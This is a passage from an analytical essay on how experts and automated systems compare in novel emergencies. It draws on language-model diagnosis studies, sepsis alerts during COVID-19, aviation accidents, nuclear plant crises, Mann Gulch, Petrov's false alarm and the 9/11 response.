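The physicians, however, could not see the patients, hear how distressed they were or ask them questions, as they normally would. Neither was an emergency physician. In the study by Knack and colleagues, emergency physicians at the bedside did better than a regression model that used recorded data. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, physicians who only read the record did worse than a language model. These results are compatible if much of a physician's advantage comes from being in the room. Neither study compared a physician at the bedside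 with a language model that reads the record, which is the comparison a hospital would most want. Models several generations newer than o1 are now available, so a new test would probably be harder for the physicians.

Diagnosis is also only part of an emergency physician's job. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, stressed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model's task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often about who needs care first, where a patient should go and what to do immediately.

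A system used for triage would also have to avoid under-triage, rating a patient as less urgent than they are. The Boston test could not measure this because it involved making diagnoses rather than rating urgency. It also included only patients whom doctors had admitted, so there were no patients to send home.

A list of possible diagnoses can include the right one and still leave out a dangerous one. In another experiment in the study, Brodeur and colleagues used practice cases to measure how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss were on each list at triage. OpenAI's o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, included a median of 92% of them, but did not do significantly better than the physicians. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarises a study of 21 language models that did relatively well on final diagnoses but struggled to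 list the possible alternatives and to handle uncertainty. In an emergency, the alternatives determine what a doctor rules out first, so a model could often name the right disease and still be unsafe to follow.

None of this evidence comes from patients selected because their illness was unusual. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out in the Science Media Centre's collection that Brodeur and colleagues did not analyse where the model failed, so nobody knows whether its errors were more common in patients with atypical symptoms. The study came closest to testing unfamiliar illness with a set of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The o1-preview model's answers included the correct diagnosis in 78% of them. It did about as well on cases published after its training data ended (74%) as on earlier ones (80%), a difference that could easily be chance.

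The later cases were new to the model but involved known diseases. A doctor who has read about a rare disease, or a model trained on descriptions of it, can recognise the first real case they encounter. When the disease itself is new, the right answer is that the patient fits no known diagnosis, but a test that gives credit only for naming the disease would give that answer none.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

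In early 2020, hospitals faced a disease that was new to both their doctors and their models. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports the number of alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after it, the model flagged 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%.

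Part of the increase arose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If the model would have flagged none of those missing patients, the same 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the rate to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker, or whose data more closely matched the model's pattern for sepsis, than those they replaced.

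Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model separated high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. The alarm could still have flagged far too many patients, because hospitals had chosen the threshold for a different mix of patients. If so, a hospital could raise the threshold without replacing the model.

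A second problem was that an alert could correctly identify a very ill patient and still prompt the wrong treatment. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals' responses to a sepsis alert assume a bacterial infection. COVID-19 is caused by a virus, and antibiotics don't work against viruses.

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts from the model, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The model had no way of detecting the problem itself, but a simple program that counted alerts could have raised the same concern, perhaps sooner. Noticing too many alerts is easier than recognising a new disease in one patient. Deciding what to do about them was harder, because switching them off also removed any warning about patients with ordinary sepsis.

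The episode therefore shows that a new disease can disrupt a hospital model within weeks, but not that doctors judged the new patients better than the model did. Knack and colleagues studied physicians during the pandemic, but their study began in September 2020, when the physicians already had months of experience with the virus.

Hospitals still have their records from early 2020, so researchers could compare what doctors wrote about the first COVID-19 patients with a language model's reading of the same notes. The model would have to be trained only on text from before the outbreak, because current models have already learned about COVID-19. Scorers would have to give credit for saying that a patient's illness matched nothing known. The researchers would also need to include patients with ordinary pneumonia from the same weeks, to count false alarms.

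## Aviation accidents and incident reports

Flight recorders log an aircraft's instruments, controls and cockpit voices second by second, so investigators can reconstruct an aviation emergency more fully than a hospital can reconstruct a medical one from its notes. A single case can prove that an action was possible, but not how often it would work. People also remember a rescue by the crew, as on Flight 72, far more readily than a routine rescue by automation.

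A case is evidence about experts and machines only if there is also an account of what would have happened with the automation, or another crew, in control. Investigators sometimes test this in a simulator, and occasionally the same fault happens to several crews, whose responses can be compared. The table lists six well-known cases, three successes followed by three failures.

| Flight | What was new to the crew | Time available | What automation contributed |
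|---|---|---|---|
| United 232 (1989) | Flying with no working flight controls | 44 minutes | Almost nothing |
| US Airways 1549 (2009) | Losing both engines at low altitude | 3.5 minutes | Protection against a stall |
| Qantas 32 (2010) | Dozens of faults at once | Nearly 2 hours | A list of faults and procedures |
| Überlingen collision (2002) | Opposite orders from a controller and a computer | Under a minute | Correct instructions to both crews |
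| Air France 447 (2009) | A known sensor fault, at an altitude where they had not practised it | 4.5 minutes | The autopilot disconnected, and the stall warning became misleading |
| Lion Air 610 (2018) | A control system missing from their manuals | 11 minutes | It caused the emergency |

### Steering with the engines

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and all three hydraulic systems failed. The pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer an aircraft and could only vary the thrust of the two remaining engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) that the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had all considered such a failure too remote to need a procedure.

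More thrust on one side turns an aircraft, and more on both sides makes it climb. But an aircraft without working flight controls also rises and falls by itself. As it slows, it loses lift and descends, which makes it speed up, gain lift and climb again. Each cycle takes about a minute in a large jet, and a change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. After a 30-second delay, half a cycle has passed and the aircraft may already be moving the other way. The pilots therefore had to act on what they expected the aircraft to do next.

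An off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger worked the two throttles, one in each hand. The crew reached the Sioux City runway at about 215 knots, descending far too fast. The right wing dropped, and the aircraft broke up and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

To find out whether other crews could have done better, the NTSB had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly the damaged aircraft in a simulator. The pilots could control speed, direction or rate of descent separately, but hardly ever all three together. The NTSB concluded that a successful runway landing was impossible and that training would not help, but it said the crew "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations". Some of the crew's success must have been luck, since landing at a chosen point and speed was largely a matter of chance. The crew of a Japanese Boeing 747 that lost all its hydraulics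 in 1985 also tried to steer with the engines, and more than 500 people died, although that aircraft had also lost most of its tail fin.

The autopilot could not have helped, because it moved the same control surfaces through the same hydraulics. But in 1995 NASA landed an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, with a computer steering by engine thrust alone. A computer can make small, well-timed changes in thrust that are very hard for a person to make. The pilots had to improvise in 1989 because no one had written such a program, and engineers wrote one once they knew the problem. Airlines never adopted it, so a crew with the same failure today would still have to improvise.

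### Over New York with no engines

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese just after leaving LaGuardia Airport and lost nearly all thrust at about 3,000 feet. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The checklist for losing both engines was three pages long and was written for failures above 20,000 feet. The crew completed most of the first part but did not reach the instructions for landing on water.

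The NTSB's report on this flight credits the captain with starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator engine in the tail, before the checklist called for it. This maintained the aircraft's electrical supply and kept its stall protection on. In the last seconds before touchdown, the flight computers used that protection to limit how far the captain's commands could raise the nose. Automation therefore contributed to a landing that people remember as a feat of flying, and it was available because the captain had departed from the checklist's order.

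Pilots in a simulator tried 15 times to return the aircraft to an airport, and eight attempts ended in a safe landing. However, the pilots knew about the emergency in advance, and in all eight successful attempts they turned towards an airport immediately. In the one run that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and choose a response, the pilot did not reach the runway. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of survival. The captain later said that turning back would have been irrevocable, and that a failed attempt could have brought the aircraft down on a crowded part of the city.

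To see what a computer could have done, Atkins (2010), in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, gave the flight's recorded position and the wind to a program from about five years before the accident. The program searched for runways within gliding distance and produced a plan in under a second. It found a path to a LaGuardia runway when it started 4, 8 or 12 seconds after the aircraft's highest point, but none when it started after 16 seconds.

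Atkins describes this as a window of about 16 seconds after the bird strike. By the NTSB's timeline, though, the aircraft reached its highest point about 19 seconds after the strike, so the last workable plan would have come about 31 seconds after the strike. That fits the failed simulator run with a 35-second delay.

The program had an easier problem than the crew. It assumed a gliding speed of 160 knots, while the recommended speed was about 223. The radius of a turn is

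*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*),

where *v* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the angle of bank. At the same bank angle, the turn at 160 knots has about half the radius of the turn at 223, which makes it easier to get back. The program also took the loss of thrust as given. The real engines were still turning, and the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them, because no instrument could show that they were beyond repair. On the other hand, the calculation ignored the little thrust that remained.

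This is probably the best available comparison between a person and a machine in a real emergency that was novel and fast. The machine worked out which runways were in reach much faster than the person did. But it had no map of the river, so it could suggest nothing once the runways were out of reach. A programmer could add the river, but in 2009 someone would have had to think of doing so beforehand.

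The captain also misjudged his speed. He believed it was safe, but the flight recorder shows that he was 15 to 19 knots below the minimum in the last 200 feet, which made the landing harder and contributed to the damage. The NTSB attributes the error partly to stress and overload, and notes that the aircraft's alert system gave priority to terrain warnings and suppressed the low-speed warning. Other pilots might have done about as well on the water, since in 11 of 12 simulated ditchings the aircraft came down at an angle similar to his or somewhat shallower. His decision to use the river is harder to compare, because the simulator pilots had been told what to attempt.

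*The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) reviews how stress affects pilots. Stress narrows attention and makes mental calculation harder, but it has much less effect on well-practised movements. This suggests that when an aircraft has lost engine power, a computer should work out the gliding range while a person flies.

### Fifty warnings and time to read them

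Shortly after a Qantas Airbus A380 left Singapore on 4 November 2010, one of its four engines burst at 7,000 feet. Fragments tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. According to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response*, the aircraft's monitoring system soon displayed a long series of warnings, more than 50 by some accounts. The pilots spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures in the air, then landed safely at Singapore.

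No procedure covered this combination of damage, but the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) describes a crew completing required actions rather than inventing new ones. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the ATSB said they worked "as a competent team in accordance with standard operating procedures". The automation supplied most of those procedures, one fault at a time, and the crew had to decide which still made sense. Their landing-distance program gave no answer until they removed an unnecessary assumption that the runway was wet. It then calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare.

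The case supports the idea that experts do better in a new situation when they have time to reason, though it is only one case. Crews of damaged aircraft don't always have that time. In 1988 a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. Burian and colleagues report that the crew completed all or much of 17 checklists in 13 minutes, largely from memory.

Qantas 32 and United 232 also had extra pilots on board. Qantas 32 had five flight crew, according to CAPA, an aviation research company, and United 232 had its off-duty instructor. An extra pilot can read, calculate or look out of a window while the others fly, which matters for proposals to fly airliners with smaller crews. But extra pilots aren't always enough, since Air France 447 crashed with three on board.

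### One fault, several crews

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, leaving two copilots in control while the captain rested. One of them raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, then fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

The 2012 final report of the BEA, the French investigation agency, concluded that the crew never understood that they had stalled. The stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to make things worse.

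The sensors recovered within about a minute, so holding the nose angle and engine power steady would probably have been enough. This remedy is as simple as the recency rule that beat Google Flu Trends, and a computer could have applied it without any airspeed reading. The aircraft might have been saved if the automation had kept flying by such a rule instead of handing control to the startled copilots. The simulator experiments on surprise help explain the copilots' reaction.

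However, other crews had coped with the same fault. The BEA examined 13 earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way. Apart from a few deliberate descents, their altitude mostly varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, although four of the crews did not recognise that their speed readings were unreliable. The accident does not show that pilots usually fail when the autopilot disconnects. Crews may not have reported every such fault, so 13 may be an undercount.

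Automation that stays on can be just as dangerous. Burian and colleagues describe a 1996 accident in which a blocked sensor sent false speeds to the autopilot of a Boeing 757. The autopilot raised the nose by 18 degrees while the automatic throttle cut the power, although the automation also had access to a correct speed reading. The pilots agreed that the backup speed indicator was right but never flew by it, and the aircraft crashed.

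With the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation itself caused the emergency. Boeing had added a program called MCAS that lowered the nose when it detected too steep an angle of attack, and it relied on a single sensor. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to nine seconds, stopped when the pilot countered it, and started again five seconds later. Three crews faced this fault in flight:

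- On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew with a third pilot in the cockpit switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, adjusted the tail by hand and flew on to Jakarta.
- The next morning, the captain of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times in the same aircraft, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. All 189 people on board died.
- On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor, as Boeing had by then advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel that moves the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. All 157 people on board died.

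These flights come closer to an experiment than a single case does, because the crews responded differently to nearly the same fault. The first crew overcame the automation but the other two did not, which shows that Boeing could not rely on pilots to do so. Its safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, but the actual failure set off several other warnings at once, which distracted the crews.

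The first crew's success did little to help the next crew. Indonesia's investigators found that the first crew had not fully reported what had happened, so mechanics returned the aircraft to service with the fault still there. The Lion Air pilots could not read about MCAS in their manuals because Boeing had left it out. Burian and colleagues describe a similar gap in a 1991 accident at Gottröra, Sweden, where an automatic system raised the power of two damaged engines and helped destroy them. Neither the pilots nor their airline knew that the system existed. Emergencies of this kind are new to the crew only because engineers have not told them about a mechanism, and experts can hardly reason about a mechanism they have never heard of.

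### Two aircraft and three sources of instructions

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they could meet. In simplified form,

time to closest approach = distance / closing speed.

When two aircraft at cruising altitude are about 35 seconds from their closest approach, their collision avoidance systems coordinate so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend.

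On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

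If both crews had followed their TCAS instructions, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. The controller was using radar data that updated more slowly and did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. Most arguments for human judgment assume that the person has information the machine lacks, but here TCAS had better information than the controller.

The Tupolev's crew had to choose between a machine and another expert, and the German investigators found that the rules on which to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew's choice therefore can't be explained simply as unreasonable distrust of a machine. A copilot did point out that TCAS had issued a climb instruction. But the conflict between the instructions was new, and the crew had less than a minute to settle it.

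The collision also shows a risk of overriding that the earlier calculation, with one expert and one model, leaves out. TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft. The Boeing's crew followed theirs and ended up in the other plane's path because the Tupolev's crew had not followed theirs. When several people or machines depend on one plan, a sensible departure by one of them can be worse than all of them following the plan, even a mediocre one. Regulators later clarified that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it.

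Such a rule suits a system whose instructions are usually right, and some cockpit warnings are not. Burian and colleagues cite a count of smoke alarms in cargo holds from 1994 to 1999, with 200 false alarms for every real one. Making an emergency landing for every alarm would nearly always be needless, but a crew that ignored them all would eventually ignore a fire.

### Reports that nobody remembers

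Famous accidents are a poor sample of emergencies. For *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2003), Burian and Barshi used confidential safety reports that pilots submitted voluntarily. They searched reports from January 1999 to July 2000 for terms such as "emergency", found just over 250, and kept the 107 that described a relevant problem. They called an event a textbook emergency if it generally involved one malfunction and pilots had practised it in a simulator and had a good checklist for it.

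| | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook emergency | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Other emergency | 6 | 79 | 85 |

Pilots and others handled 86% of the textbook emergencies well, but only 7% of the rest. Burian and colleagues stress that these percentages are not rates for aviation as a whole, because pilots tend to report events that went badly.

The contrast between the rows is more robust than the percentages. The odds of good handling were 19 to 3 in textbook emergencies and 6 to 79 in the others, and the ratio between them is

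(19 / 3) / (6 / 79) ≈ 83.

If pilots were ten times as likely to report an emergency that went badly as one that went well, correcting for this would raise the shares handled well to 98% and 43%, but the odds ratio would still be 83. It would change only if this reporting bias differed between the two kinds of emergency.

A more serious problem is that the two classifications overlap. An event counted as textbook partly because a good checklist existed, and as handled well partly because the procedures were well written and easy to use. A report of a missing or confusing checklist would therefore tend to fall in the bottom right of the table even if the pilots flew perfectly, so some of the difference reflects the quality of the written procedures.

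Some of the "other" emergencies were not novel. One pilot had no checklist for landing gear that would not retract, which is a known fault. The counts also do not separate the effects of novelty from those of time pressure, and they do not compare pilots with machines. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that training and experience carry over easily to any emergency. Pilots seem to do best with single faults for which they have practised a procedure, which are also the emergencies that engineers can most easily automate.

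### When the pilot cannot act

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with an automatic system that prevents the aircraft from hitting the ground. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is moments away, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot.

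The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Case histories are unusually convincing here because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it. The designers made the system wait until after a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up, so that it would rarely interfere with deliberate low flying. The emergency is sudden but not novel, and the system does not need information about why the pilot has stopped responding.

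Garmin's Autoland does something similar for small aircraft, but it has to carry out a whole landing. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport based on runways and weather, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It made its first emergency landing on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air that had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and Autoland took over and landed near Denver.

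*Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (AIN, 2025) reports that Garmin's Autoland system broadcast by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, although neither pilot was. They had put on oxygen masks and chosen to leave the system on. Their company said the situation was complex and the pilots wanted to avoid adding further variables, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service.

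The US Federal Aviation Administration had approved Garmin's Autoland only for use when the pilot cannot fly. Automatic landing systems on airliners need two or three copies of important equipment to meet a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Garmin argued for a lower standard because a flight without a working pilot has little chance of landing safely otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that an automatic system lands safely 99 times in 100. If the pilot is unconscious, the system raises the chance of survival from near zero to 99%. But if the pilots are healthy and would have landed safely 999 times in 1,000, leaving it on makes a crash ten times as likely.

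The King Air pilots may have been right to think they were less likely than usual to land safely themselves, since a loss of cabin pressure can impair judgment. They could have taken back control, but their options were limited while Autoland was flying. They said over the radio that they could use only the emergency frequency. Autoland also cannot abort a landing and try again, and The Air Current found that the flight manual did not mention this. Pilots who supervise the system without knowing its limits are in a worryingly similar position to the first 737 MAX crews.

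By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but it had only one recorded emergency use (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success in one attempt is very weak evidence of reliability in real emergencies, because a system that worked only half the time would have an even chance of the same record. Garmin's test flights are better evidence that the system can land, but they cannot show how it would perform with damage or weather that the testers did not try.

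## Case histories from disaster response, power plants and driverless cars

In an emergency at a nuclear power plant, as on an airliner, automatic systems act first, and the operators then decide whether to leave them running. These cases have the same limits as famous air accidents, so they are most useful in pairs where people departed from a procedure or overrode an automatic system, once with a good result and once with a bad one.

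### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts that two minutes later the pressure dropped sharply, and two emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, so they thought the system had plenty of water and worried that it would fill completely. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core had no water around it for long periods, and the core was severely damaged. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

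The gauge was probably accurate. The operators had learned that a high level in the pressuriser meant the reactor was full, which was normally true. But as the pressure fell, some of the water in the reactor turned to steam and pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the reactor was emptying. The falling pressure could have warned the operators, but they took more than four hours to realise their mistake.

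Other investigations blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had kept the cooling on, but did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. It found that the US nuclear regulator had paid more attention to large leaks than to small ones. According to btw.media, the operators had done better than the national average in licensing. The same article describes a similar fault in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also interrupted the emergency pumps, but they closed off the leak in time. The industry had therefore seen this kind of emergency before 1979, although the crew had not.

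### Two plants and one tsunami

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. All four reactors at the Fukushima Daini plant shut down automatically, Unit 1 within about two minutes, according to the *Chronology of Main Events at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station Unit 1* by the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The first tsunami wave arrived 36 minutes after the earthquake. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and three of the four had lost every means of passing that heat to the sea, according to Kawamura and Narabayashi's *Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned*.

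*Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), a review by the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), describes how automatic systems supplied the first cooling water. The operators then lowered the pressure in the reactors and pumped in water from another source, as their emergency procedures directed. This kept the cores cool, but the heat could not escape, and pressure rose in the containment structures around three of the reactors.

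From this point, the staff had to improvise. Managers who knew the electrical system well helped work out how to power new pump motors from buildings that the tsunami had not damaged. Head office found motors and cable and sent them by helicopter and truck. About 200 workers then installed the motors and nine kilometres of temporary cable in 36 hours. Normal heat removal returned to Unit 1 early on 14 March, before the pressure rose to a level where the operators would have had to release gas from the containment. By that afternoon it was working at all four reactors.

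The staff therefore departed from the plan only after carrying out the parts that still applied. A better control system might have made the early decisions as well as they did, but it could not have fetched a motor or carried a cable.

TEPCO's other plant, Fukushima Daiichi, was about ten kilometres away, and three of its reactors suffered core damage. At Unit 1, the operators lost their lighting and instruments. They switched off an emergency cooling system because they feared it was short of water, and reported this to the operations desk at the site's emergency centre. The message never reached senior managers, who thought the system was still running and worried more about Unit 2. INPO concludes that Unit 1 needed the most urgent attention.

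Following procedure also caused trouble at Unit 3. Operators there shut down a cooling pump they thought was about to break, which was consistent with their training and procedures. They planned to switch to a low-pressure water supply but had not checked that they could. The valves they needed would not open because the batteries were failing, the reactor's pressure rose, and the low-pressure supply could not force water in. The old pump may have been delivering very little by then, but INPO suggests that operators in that situation should consider running a pump until it fails.

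Staff at both Daini and Daiichi improvised. At Daiichi, for example, they revived gauges with temporary batteries. But Daini had suffered less damage and still had one outside power line and nearly all its control room instruments, so its staff knew the condition of each reactor. Its better outcome therefore does not show that its staff were better at improvising. Both plants were also lucky that the tsunami came during the day in a normal working week. INPO judged that night or weekend staff would have been too few for the first hours.

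### The escape fire at Mann Gulch

A fire crew in Mann Gulch, Montana, had only seconds to act, whereas the hundreds of people at Fukushima Daini had days to carry out their unusual plan. On 5 August 1949, smokejumpers (firefighters who arrive by parachute) were walking down the gulch towards the Missouri River when they found fire blocking their way. At about 5:45 p.m. they turned back uphill. In *Mann Gulch Fire*, Rothermel (1993) combined survivors' accounts with a mathematical model of fire spread to estimate how fast the crew and the fire moved.

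| Part of the retreat | Crew's speed (feet per minute) | Fire's speed (feet per minute) | Crew's lead at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| From turning back to dropping their heavy tools | 170 | 170–280 | 4–6 minutes |
| From dropping their tools to the escape fire | 360 | 360–610 | About 1 minute |
| Beyond the escape fire | About 400 | 600–750 | 15–30 seconds |

These estimates, which Rothermel warns nobody can verify, suggest that the fire gained on the crew even though they kept speeding up. They had moved out of the trees into dry grass, where the wind was stronger and fire spreads faster, and they may not have recognised the danger. Rothermel first ran the calculations on a 1970s pocket calculator, so a machine with good data on wind and vegetation might have warned the crew before they reached the grass. But no such fire model existed in 1949, and the crew's radio had broken when it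 was dropped from the plane.

When the fire was about 50 yards behind them, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit the grass with a match and urged the others to join him on the burned ground, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn. Dodge later said he had never heard of such a fire and that it had just seemed "logical", according to exl.pages.dev's *Mann Gulch Fire*. This is a very clear example of someone reasoning from causes to a new action in seconds, and it counts against the idea that only recognition is fast enough for such emergencies.

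Nobody stayed with Dodge. Rothermel estimates that the crew paused for no more than 15 seconds beside the escape fire, and they did not understand what it was for. Two of them, thinking it was meant to shield them from the main fire, climbed along its edge to a gap in the rocks and survived. The squad leader, William Hellman, climbed along the other side of the escape fire, ended up between the two fires, and died of burns the next day. In all, 13 men died. Dodge lay face down on the burned ground while the main fire passed and, by his own account in Wildfire Today, stood up without burns.

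Rothermel compares this with the 1985 Butte fire in Idaho, which trapped 73 firefighters. They took refuge in large areas that crews had cleared beforehand, where they lay under reflective shelters for an hour or two while a more intense fire burned around them. Five went to hospital, and none died. Investigators estimated that at least 60 would have died without the cleared areas and shelters.

The cleared areas worked on the same principle as Dodge's fire, but the firefighters in 1985 had trained for being trapped, and their leaders could reassure them by radio. None of them tried to run. The crew at Mann Gulch had only seconds to decide whether to walk into a fire that their foreman had just started. They reasonably refused because they had never heard of an escape fire, so Dodge's expertise saved only him.

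### Five missiles on a screen

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. He had ten minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", but Petrov reported a false alarm, and no missiles came.

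Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the cause was sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. If so, the five launches were not independent evidence, because different clouds had produced the same error.

Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert:

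- He expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles.
- The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it.
- Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, as RFE/RL reports.
- The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances, he told the BBC in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. Forden and colleagues write that the satellites were supposed to give about 30 minutes' warning of an attack and the radars at most 15. If Petrov decided within ten minutes, the radars would probably have shown nothing by then, even in a real attack.

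The other reasons were better, and some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 10,000, that the system would certainly detect it, and that it gives a false alarm of this kind on one night in 1,000. The odds of a real attack after an alarm are then

(1 / 10,000) / (1 / 1,000) = 1 / 10,

or a chance of about 9%. If only one attack in ten would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms typically look like this one, the chance falls to about 1%. A new system with an unknown rate of false alarms deserves less trust, however confident its own rating is. But the result depends on the assumption about how a war would start, and Petrov could not check it.

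Petrov also thought luck played a part. Thirty years later, he told the BBC that the odds had been 50–50 and that he had never been sure. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed any of the others would have reported an attack. If he was right, the case is evidence for one person's judgment but not for that of trained officers in general.

The popular story overstates how certain it is that Petrov prevented a war. The alerts also went automatically to the General Staff, and Soviet commanders may well have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. Chatham House describes a more limited danger, that an alert could have led to a preliminary command readying forces to receive a launch order.

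Forden and colleagues report that the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite with a different viewing angle, so that the same reflection could not cause a false reading in both. An independent measurement might have spared Petrov the decision.

### Boats, maps and badges in New York

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, hundreds of organisations had to improvise at once. Kendra and Wachtendorf's *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster* describes what University of Delaware researchers saw during more than 750 hours of observation, which began within two days of the attacks and continued for two months.

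The evacuation of lower Manhattan by water was the quickest improvisation. Coast Guard officials estimated that about 500,000 people left on ferries, tour boats, military vessels and private craft. Nobody had planned an evacuation on that scale. Crews began carrying people without waiting for orders, and Coast Guard officers on a harbour pilots' boat then directed vessels as they arrived. The Coast Guard let its inspectors at the piers decide when a boat could exceed its legal passenger limit. The inspectors had to avoid overloading boats or leaving people behind, and they could see both the boats and the crowds.

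One Coast Guard officer called the operation "ad hoc", while another described it as an extension of an existing search and rescue plan for events such as a ferry accident. Both descriptions fit, because the boats, crews and piers already existed and most people did work they knew how to do, but in a new arrangement. David Mendonça, an engineer who studies emergency response, and other researchers compare this kind of improvisation to jazz, in which musicians start from a tune they know. A project at the New Jersey Institute of Technology set out to compare improvisation after the 2001 attacks with the response to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

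Other inventions took days or weeks. The city had lost its emergency operations centre, so its staff rebuilt it at a cruise-ship pier already reserved for a bioterrorism exercise on 12 September. There, city specialists, students, professors and employees of a software company set up a workshop that produced maps of the changed streets. As demand grew, they added a service desk and an online system for tracking requests. From 15 September the city also issued its own security badges. The early ones were paper and anyone could copy them, so the city replaced them with plastic photo badges over several weeks.

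A solution that helped one group could cause problems for another. A supervisor with about 20 badges needed more than 20 workers inside a building, so he or she sent in 20, had one of them bring the badges back out, and used them to admit another 19. The repairs went faster, but the number of badges no longer limited the number of people inside. Two city departments also argued over equipment for washing trucks, because one wanted it immediately and the other wanted to design a heated version for the winter.

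Kendra and Wachtendorf count an idea as creative only if it is new and succeeds, so their examples cannot show how often improvisation works. They are more convincing about what improvisation depends on. They argue that planning makes people better at improvising because it supplies equipment, roles and working relationships that remain stable while other things change. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* notes that emergency managers have nonetheless tended to see improvisation as a sign that somebody failed to plan.

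### Driverless cars in a power cut

The Manhattan evacuation worked partly because people on the spot could make decisions without asking permission. The need for permission contributed to the difficulty driverless cars had in San Francisco in December 2025.

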